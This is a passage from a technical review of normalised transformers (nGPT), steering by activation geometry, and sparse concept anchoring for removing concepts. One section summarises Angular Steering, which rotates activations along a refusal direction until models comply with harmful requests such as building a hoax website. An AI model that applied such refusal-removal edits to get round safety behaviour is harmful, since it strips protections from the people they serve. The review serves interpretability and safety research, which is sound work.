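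Later comparisons found smaller gains. In *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025) replaced most of the exact rescaling with multiplication by constants. Their model converged up to 40% faster than a baseline GPT that already normalised part of its attention computation. It also matched or beat nGPT, so nGPT's advantage over that baseline can't have been much more than 40% in their setup.

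Franke and colleagues attribute the benefit to controlling length. If the blocks' outputs point in unrelated directions, the length of h grows with the square root of the number of blocks, and later blocks need ever larger outputs to have any influence. Fixing the lengths prevents this and makes it easier to find one learning rate that suits every layer, whether or not the vectors are spread evenly.

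In the largest test so far, *Training nGPT* (Loshchilov and Ginsburg, August 2026) trained six models with 1 to 30 billion parameters that mix attention with Mamba-2 layers and use only some of their parameters for each token. At every size, the normalised model's validation loss was 2.6% to 3.4% lower than the ordinary model's. The largest normalised model reached the ordinary model's loss with about half the tokens, with roughly 6% overhead per step.

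This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sphere either, because the normalised models also used a new optimiser and learning-rate schedule. In normalised models of up to 7 billion parameters, one change to the optimiser reduced the tokens needed by 15–20%. Loshchilov and Ginsburg conclude that most of the gain comes from normalisation and the rest of the recipe together, but they didn't test each part separately.

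The learning rate still needs tuning when lengths are fixed. Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, found that the best learning rate for a small nGPT was wrong for wider models and longer training runs, and derived rules for adjusting it. *Language Modeling with Hyperspherical Flows* (2026) adapts the normalised step to a diffusion language model, which generates text by gradually removing noise rather than by ordinary next-token prediction, and reports better results than with the standard design.

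### Clusters and traceability

The two nGPT papers measure losses, benchmark scores and properties of the weights, but don't test probes, SAEs or steering. Their most relevant finding is that nGPT's token embeddings are not uniform on the sphere. Loshchilov and colleagues plotted the cosines between pairs of embeddings and found clusters, which they suggest may reflect natural patterns in language.

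Training on the sphere affected directions as well as lengths. In the ordinary GPT, some attention matrices were nearly low-rank. Rescaling their vectors to length 1 after training reduced this, but they were still closer to low-rank than nGPT's matrices.

Fixed length may make it harder for interpretability researchers to separate out what each block added to the hidden state. They can do this in an ordinary transformer because the hidden state is a sum of block outputs. nGPT divides the state by an input-dependent length after every block, or 72 times in a 36-layer model. Some interpretability researchers are trying to remove such divisions. In *Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025) removed LayerNorm, the normalisation step in GPT-2, from models as large as GPT-2 XL.

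### Arithmetic and permutations

A small experiment suggests that keeping hidden states on a sphere suits some tasks and not others. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) studied grokking, in which networks memorise their training examples and generalise to new ones only much later. He trained small transformers on 30% of all possible problems and tested them on the rest. The spherical version scaled the hidden state to length 1 before and after every block and normalised the output vectors.

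The table gives the number of passes through the training data before a network generalised, averaged over ten runs. The spherical networks in it were trained without weight decay.

| Task | Ordinary network | Spherical network |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113, low learning rate | 54,160 | 2,480 |
| Addition modulo 113, higher learning rate | 7,800 | 820 |
| Multiplication modulo 113 | 28,220 | 2,200 |
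| Combining permutations of five objects (S5) | 39,900 in the eight runs that succeeded | No run succeeded within 100,000 |

On permutations, the spherical networks got every training example right but did little better than chance on new ones. Yildirim suggests that the constraint helps only when it matches the structure of the task. The number circles that Prieto and colleagues found for addition modulo 113 fit on a sphere because all their points are the same distance from the origin. Unlike adding two numbers, combining two permutations gives a result that can depend on their order, and the known solutions to the permutation task don't use simple circles.

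But a solution for permutations can still exist on the sphere. We can write each permutation as a five-by-five table with a single 1 in every row and column and 0s elsewhere. Each table is a vector of 25 numbers with length √5, so all 120 permutations lie on one sphere. The failure therefore comes from training, and other settings might avoid it. Yildirim doesn't claim that the sphere and permutations are incompatible either.

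In all ten runs, an ordinary network that gave every token equal attention also learned addition without the delay, so the sphere is not the only way to remove it.

Yildirim also measured how prominent the sines and cosines behind the number circles were. In the ordinary network, a single frequency explained up to 54% of the variance in the feed-forward activations. In the spherical network, it explained up to 63% without weight decay but no more than about 29% with it, so fixed length alone didn't determine how prominent the frequencies were. Keeping only the five strongest frequencies preserved over 99% accuracy in the successful networks, so they had found the same kind of solution.

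### Adding a direction or turning towards it

Researchers can also treat an ordinary model's activations as points on a sphere when they steer it. The usual additive update, h′ = h + αv, changes both the direction and the length of the activation. Suppose h is (3, 4), v is (1, 0) and α is 2.33. The update gives (5.33, 4), raising the cosine with v from 0.6 to 0.8 and the length from 5 to 6.67.

An update that keeps the length is

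h′ = ‖h‖ (γv + √(1 − γ²) u)

where γ is the desired cosine with v, and u is the unit vector along the part of h perpendicular to v. With γ = 0.8, the result is (4, 3), which points the same way as the additive result but still has length 5. The perpendicular part, which carries the features unrelated to v, has shrunk from 4 to 3. Addition leaves it at 4.

A different drawback of addition is that the same α turns a long activation less than a short one. Adding 2.33v to (30, 40) raises the cosine only from 0.6 to 0.63. Activations usually get longer from layer to layer, so an α that works at one layer may be too weak or too strong at another.

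*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) rotates activations within a fixed plane. The first axis of the plane is a refusal direction, computed from the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The second is the main direction in which this refusal direction varies across layers. The method rotates each activation's component in the plane to a chosen angle and leaves the perpendicular component unchanged.

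This protects the other features but limits the strength of the edit. If an activation has coordinates (3, 4) in the plane and a component of length 12 outside it, its total length is 13. Rotating the in-plane part fully towards refusal gives (5, 0), so the cosine with the refusal direction can't exceed 5/13, or about 0.38.

Vu and Nguyen tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters at 10-degree intervals around the circle. The models refused harmful requests over one arc and complied over the opposite one, though the effect was weakest in Gemma 2 9B. When asked for a hoax website, Qwen2.5-7B refused at 20 degrees, complied at 200 and offered advice on building a responsible website at 300. Rotation in a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models, so the choice of plane matters.

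Rotating every activation made the two 3-billion-parameter models incoherent over a wide range of angles. Rotating only activations that already pointed towards refusal mostly prevented this, though Qwen2.5-3B still lost benchmark accuracy at rotations between 160 and 280 degrees. Vu and Nguyen blame interference from other features that share the plane, which would be more common in small models, but they didn't measure those features' directions. They also acknowledge that their way of choosing the plane may not work for other behaviours.

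### Six operations compared

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) compares six operations to separate the effects of angle and length. The table shows each operation applied to two activations, with v = (1, 0) and settings that give the first activation a cosine of 0.8 with v.

| Operation | Setting | (3, 4) becomes | (0, 10) becomes |
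|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add 2.33v | (5.33, 4) | (2.33, 10) |
| Addition, then restoring the length | Add 2.33v | (4, 3) | (2.27, 9.74) |
| Matched addition | Cosine 0.8 | (5.33, 4) | (13.33, 10) |
| Spherical steering | Cosine 0.8 | (4, 3) | (8, 6) |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | Turn 16.3° | (4, 3) | (2.8, 9.6) |
| Spherical steering with scaled length | Cosine 0.8, length × 1.2 | (4.8, 3.6) | (9.6, 7.2) |

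Matched addition uses a different α for each token so that every activation reaches the target cosine. It produces the same directions as spherical steering, so any difference between their effects must come from the activations' lengths.

They first tested whether concept information lies in the direction of activations or in their length, using seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Linear probes did almost as well on activations scaled to length 1 as on the originals, while probes given only the length were close to chance. These concepts can therefore be read from direction alone. Other properties may depend on length, as ambiguity does in some vision encoders.

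Aparin and Gaintseva then steered each model at a layer three-quarters of the way through. Matched addition makes an activation that starts perpendicular to v 0.5% longer at a target cosine of 0.1 (weak steering) and 40% longer at 0.7 (strong steering). At high target cosines, spherical steering raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text) much more than matched addition did, and lowered accuracy on exam questions more.

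To confirm that length was responsible, they kept the target cosine at 0.7 and multiplied the length of the spherical result by 1.2. Perplexity fell by a factor of about 1.8, while scores for the steered behaviour changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points. In every test at this target, perplexity was lowest at 1.2, the largest multiplier they tried, so the best value may be higher.

### Why extra length might help

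Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for other information alongside the steered concept. This can't be the whole explanation, because later blocks normalise the activation before using it, so the next block receives the same input whatever the activation's length. Extra length does make later blocks change the activation's direction less, which may help if those blocks produce poor outputs when given an unusual input.

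Neither explanation accounts for their finding that restoring the original length after ordinary addition made little difference, even though this also changes only the length. Rotation by a fixed angle kept the length too, but gave much higher perplexity than addition with the length restored. How the edit is distributed over tokens evidently matters as well.

Other experiments favour preserving the length of activations. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) found that a rotation worked better than a matched additive update at making models safer on harmful prompts. Its method moves activations from harmless prompts very little, whereas Aparin and Gaintseva edited every token. According to *Steering Geometry* (2026), Spherical Steering is also selective, rotating only activations that lean far enough towards the opposite of the target.

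### Angular control without uniformity

These steering experiments used ordinary language models, trained without a repulsion term. They show that direction carries most of the information about several concepts and that changing direction changes behaviour, but not that evenly spread activations are easier to steer, since activations in a narrow cone can also be rotated.

Rotation may suit ordinary models because their activations already have similar lengths within a layer. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found this in seven models, and *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) relies on the same pattern in four when it restores the original length after steering. But Aparin and Gaintseva found much more variation in length in Gemma 2.

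Uniformity would hardly help later layers handle strong steering, because even a perfectly uniform training set would give them practically no inputs as close to v as the steered activations. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and v has a standard deviation of 1/64, so a cosine of 0.7 is about 45 standard deviations from the mean.

Fixed length could make strong steering harder. In nGPT, the first step after an edit scales the state back to length 1, so any extra length affects only one block. Extra length kept strongly steered text fluent in ordinary models, and if that result carries over, nGPT would lose this benefit. Steering an nGPT and an ordinary model trained on the same data would test this, and adding a version trained with repulsion would separate the effect of fixed length from that of repulsion. The next section covers concept anchoring, which fixes chosen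 directions during training and then edits along them.

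## Anchoring a concept during training and removing it afterwards

Steering usually begins with a search for a concept's direction in a finished model, but Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, choose the direction before training. They add loss terms that draw the concept towards it and later remove the concept by editing along that direction. The method also fixes the length of embeddings and repels examples from each other and from a chosen direction.

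Fraser and Wielopolski tested the method on an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into an embedding and then rebuilds the input. The inputs are colours, each described by three numbers between 0 and 1 for red, green and blue. Colours vary in three independent ways, but unit vectors in three dimensions vary in only two, so a unit-length embedding needs at least four coordinates. They used four or five.

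### Repelling all pairs

The encoder scales each embedding to length 1, as nGPT does with hidden states. A separation term then repels the embeddings in a batch from one another:

separation = mean of (zᵢ·zⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over all pairs i ≠ j

The high exponent gives this repulsion a very short range. A pair with cosine 0.99, about 8 degrees apart, contributes 0.37, but the contribution falls to 0.006 at cosine 0.95 and 0.00003 at 0.9 (26 degrees). For similar pairs, c¹⁰⁰ is close to exp((c − 1)/0.01), so the term weights them roughly as InfoNCE does at a temperature of 0.01. The term separates near-duplicates but hardly affects looser clusters. If the 512 training colours were spread evenly over the sphere in four dimensions, neighbours would be about 20 degrees apart, and the term would have almost no effect on them.

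Because the exponent is even, the term also repels opposite vectors: a cosine of −0.99 contributes 0.37, the same as a cosine of 0.99. *Experiment 2.5*, a project notebook from September 2025, instead rescales the cosine to (c + 1)/2 before raising it to the power 100, so opposite vectors contribute nothing.

An earlier form of the repulsion grew as 1/d², where d is the straight-line distance between two points, so a pair 0.01 apart would add 10,000 to the loss. In *Side quests in curriculum learning and regularization*, this repulsion pushed points off the sphere while a penalty on lengths other than 1 pulled them back, and the total loss reached nearly 10,000 with only six colours. Repulsion based on angle moves points along the sphere without changing their length.

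### Attraction to a direction and repulsion from it

Four other terms position particular concepts. In the table, red's chosen direction is v = (1, 0, 0, 0), and the last column gives each penalty for the embedding (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0).

| Term | Applies to | Penalty | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Examples labelled "red" | 1 − z·v | 0.40 |
| Subspace | Examples labelled "vibrant" | Sum of squared coordinates outside the first two | 0.64 |
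| Anti-subspace | All examples | Square of the first coordinate | 0.36 |
| Anti-anchor | All examples | max(0, −z·v), which penalises the side opposite red | 0 |

The subspace term suits concepts that a single direction can't represent. For instance, vivid hues form a circle, so the term confines them to a plane without fixing each hue's position within it.

The anti-subspace and anti-anchor terms are forms of targeted repulsion, which keeps examples away from a chosen place, whereas the separation term keeps examples away from one another. A set of embeddings can satisfy either kind of term without satisfying the other. If every embedding were at (0, 1, 0, 0), both targeted penalties would be zero and the separation term would be at its maximum. The separation term would be almost zero if the embeddings covered the sphere evenly, but the anti-subspace penalty would then average 1/4, the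 mean squared coordinate of a random unit vector in four dimensions.

Targeted repulsion needs no labels, but it also pushes away red examples, so it works against the anchor. Fraser and Wielopolski therefore change the loss weights during training. The anti-subspace term is strong at first, to clear the dimension. The anchor becomes dominant after about 200 of the 1,500 steps, and the anti-subspace term falls to near zero by halfway through. They found no fixed weights that worked well in any of their experiments.

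### Few and noisy labels

Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 autoencoders for each main experiment. On average, each had 83 "red" labels among 96,064 training samples, or about 0.09%. They assigned the labels at random, with probability

0.08 × [r(1 − g/2 − b/2)]⁸

where r, g and b are the amounts of red, green and blue. Pure red therefore gets the label only 8% of the time, and similar colours sometimes get it too. By this formula, only about one label in six goes to pure red.

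The task is somewhat easier than the small percentage makes it look. The 96,064 samples are repeated draws from the same 512 colours, so pure red appears about 188 times and gets the label about 15 times. Colours also vary smoothly, so a label on one reddish colour helps position its neighbours.

### Suppressing red

To suppress red in a trained model, Fraser and Wielopolski subtract the embedding's component along the anchor:

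z′ = z − (z·v)v

Pure red's embedding lies almost exactly on v, so removing the component along v leaves almost nothing, and the decoder's output then depends mainly on its biases. If that output were middle grey, the mean squared error for red would be 0.25. The measured error for red rose from 0 to 0.28, but the error stayed at 0 for lime and purple, whose embeddings are perpendicular to red's.

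The formula as written removes negative components as well as positive ones, so it would also erase cyan, which lies opposite red. The paper's appendix gives a version that acts only on positive components, which would explain why suppression left cyan intact.

The side effects were larger for colours more similar to red. The edit moves an embedding by its component along v, so if the decoder is roughly linear over that distance, the squared error should grow with the square of that similarity. This relationship explained 99% of the variance in the error in the selected model, and 95% on average over the 60 runs, with a standard deviation of 2 points.

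The geometry predicts the size of the error better than it predicts the type of error. In *Experiment 2.5*, which anchored only red, suppression turned red to grey but made red-orange look green.

### Why deleting red also damaged cyan

Suppression is reversible because it doesn't change the model's weights. To remove the concept permanently, Fraser and Wielopolski zero all the weights that write to or read from the anchored coordinate. The table shows how much each edit increases reconstruction error. Each group of rows describes one model chosen from many runs. In the main experiments, the final criterion for choosing the model was how selective the edit was.

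| Model | Edit | Red | Cyan | Lime, purple, black, grey, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors for red and vivid hues, 4 coordinates | Suppression | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Deletion | +0.33 | +0.34 | 0.00 |
| Anchor for red only, 4 coordinates | Suppression | +0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Deletion | +0.33 | +0.25 | 0.00 |
| Anchor for red plus targeted repulsion, 5 coordinates | Suppression | +0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
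| | Deletion | +0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Without targeted repulsion, deleting the coordinate damaged cyan about as much as red, because the two colours lay at opposite ends of it. The colour wheel created by the subspace term can't be the only cause, since cyan was also damaged in the model trained without that term. Red and cyan differ as much as possible in all three colour values, so a network that keeps similar colours together would tend to place them far apart. Toy models of superposition can likewise fit two features into one dimension by storing them in opposite directions.

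The separation term didn't prevent this sharing. Its published form penalises exactly opposite vectors but gives such a pair no sideways push, and its weight fades in the second half of training. The anti-subspace and anti-anchor terms address the problem by clearing everything but red from the coordinate. In the model that used them, deletion left cyan unharmed.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of targeted repulsion, because the model also had a fifth coordinate and an extra hidden layer in both the encoder and decoder. The extra coordinate was probably necessary, because if all the other colours avoided one of four coordinates, they would have to fit on an ordinary sphere, whose surface has only two dimensions. Reserving a coordinate for one concept leaves one fewer for everything else, which matters far more in a space with four dimensions than in one with thousands.

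Targeted repulsion isn't always needed. In another experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski confined vivid colours to a plane and then deleted both of the plane's coordinates. Errors rose by 0.16 to 0.33 for the four hues in the published results but stayed at 0 for black, grey and white. Both ends of each axis belonged to the concept they wanted to remove, so it didn't matter that red and cyan shared an axis.

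### Where a deleted colour goes

Deletion was less reliable than suppression. Across the 60 runs, similarity to red explained an average of 86% of the variance in the error, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The table shows the best model, which reached 98%, so its results are better than those of a typical run.

The variation arises because deletion happens before the network scales the embedding to length 1. Suppose red's embedding is (0.999, 0.02, −0.03, 0.02, 0.01). Deleting the first coordinate leaves a vector of length 0.04, which scaling turns into (0, 0.47, −0.71, 0.47, 0.24). Small values that had no particular meaning now determine the whole output. If red became a random colour, the expected error would be 1/3, close to the measured 0.34. Fraser writes in *Concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring*, a 2026 Manifund grant page with progress reports,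 that choosing a replacement for the deleted concept solves the problem of variation between runs.

Deletion may also leave a trace. Fraser and Wielopolski point out that the encoder's output before scaling could be unusually short for red inputs, which would reveal that the model once had a concept there. Someone with access to those activations might use this to help recover the concept.

### The missing test of general repulsion

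The argument for the separation term is plausible. *Experiment 1.8*, an earlier notebook, notes that penalising length alone makes embeddings bunch up on one side of the sphere. Moving the whole initial cluster outwards is an easy way to give every embedding length 1. If all colours ended up near red's anchor, suppressing red would damage them all.

But the paper doesn't compare models trained with and without the separation term. *Experiment 1.8* comes closest, training a network with each of the 31 possible combinations of five regularisers, 16 of which include separation. It used an exponent of 10, a penalty on length instead of exact scaling, and one random seed. It was designed to show how each term shapes the embedding space, so we can't use it to determine whether separation makes later edits more selective.

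The reconstruction task already pushes different colours apart, because the decoder can't rebuild two colours from the same embedding. Short-range repulsion adds to this only where embeddings are very close. It is uncertain whether the extra push matters, and general repulsion did not prevent the damage to cyan.

### Anchoring red in a transformer

Fraser has since tried the method on small transformers similar to nGPT, with 64-dimensional hidden states of length 1. The models learn to complete equations such as "red + blue = purple" in a vocabulary of 216 colours. They never receive colour values, yet linear probes can recover the red, green and blue values of colours left out of the probes' training. In 64 dimensions, the cosine between a random unit vector and a chosen axis has a standard deviation of 0.125, so there is room to reserve an axis before training starts.

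Each label applies to a whole equation, as a document label would, and doesn't indicate which word is red. About 0.12% of the training lines are labelled. Pure red appears in 31% of the labelled lines, and the ten reddest colours account for 85%. Fraser used the anchor and anti-subspace terms but not the pairwise separation term.

The anchor alone moved red to the chosen direction, but it moved the other colours towards it too. At first, it pulled equally on the states at every position in a labelled equation, including the other colour and the plus sign. Shifting all the states towards the anchor is one way to lower this loss. Later layers can compensate for a shift that all the states share, as with the cone in ordinary language models, so training on the task does little to prevent it.

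Fraser then tested the anti-subspace term and an anchor applied only to the first colour in the equation, both separately and together. Both remedies helped, restricting the anchor helped more, and the benefits partly added up. But restricting the anchor requires knowing which word expresses the concept, and document labels don't include that information.

A later version used the network's own states to determine the position. It calculated the anchor loss for every word and combined the losses with a smooth minimum, which puts most of the pull on the state already closest to the anchor. When either colour could trigger the label, the pull fell on the red one, and the result was as selective as when the training code specified red's position. Non-red colours were about as close to perpendicular to the anchor as in models without one, and reddish colours were partly aligned with it.

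All the anchored models had an accuracy within 0.02 of the ordinary model's. Fraser could keep the anchor's weight constant and train for half as long, but spreading the same total amount of targeted repulsion evenly over training lost the gradation between red and similar colours.

These results show that placing a concept in this setting doesn't require pairwise separation, and that targeted repulsion can correct a specific fault. They don't show that anyone can remove red from a transformer. Fraser wrote on Manifund around August 2026 that he had not yet tested interventions. The plan in the project's code repository, z0u's *SCA2*, is to anchor an operation such as addition and suppress it, and later to test whether a model can lose the ability to complete an equation but still recognise whether one is correct.

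### From colours to language

Colour is an unusually favourable domain for anchoring because each input is a single point in a known space, so its embedding can lie entirely on the anchor without losing other information. A word in a sentence has many properties. If its state has a cosine of 0.8 with an anchor for deception, the part perpendicular to the anchor has length 0.6 and must encode everything else, such as the topic, the grammar and the speaker. This part shrinks as the state gets closer to the anchor, and a state exactly on the anchor would encode nothing else about the word.

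The perpendicular part may also contain another copy of the concept. Fraser argues on Manifund that searching a finished model can miss some of a concept's directions, which is a weakness of SAEs and probes. But the anchor term only rewards a component along v and doesn't penalise copies elsewhere. Attention could also have carried the information to other words before the edit. A convincing test of removal would be to train a new probe on the edited states and fine-tune the edited model to see how quickly the ability returns.

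Fraser also says that the geometry bounds the side effects before anyone makes the edit, but this bound applies only at the edited layer. The prediction for colours also held at the output because the decoder was small and nearly linear over the relevant distances. Fraser and Wielopolski also had a formula for how similar any colour is to red, which nobody has for how similar a sentence is to deception.

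The method also requires a list of concepts before training, so it can't help with a dangerous ability that nobody anticipated. Fraser and Wielopolski expect that more complicated concepts may need a larger share of labels, and that many anchors used at once may compete with one another and with the task.

A comparison with ordinary steering would show whether anchoring is worth the effort. The colour experiments don't include an unanchored autoencoder in which researchers find red's direction after training and remove it. That would be a strong baseline, since linear probes could read the colours in the unanchored transformers. Fraser plans to compare anchoring with steering through SAEs and with gradient routing, which localises a concept by controlling which weights its examples can change.
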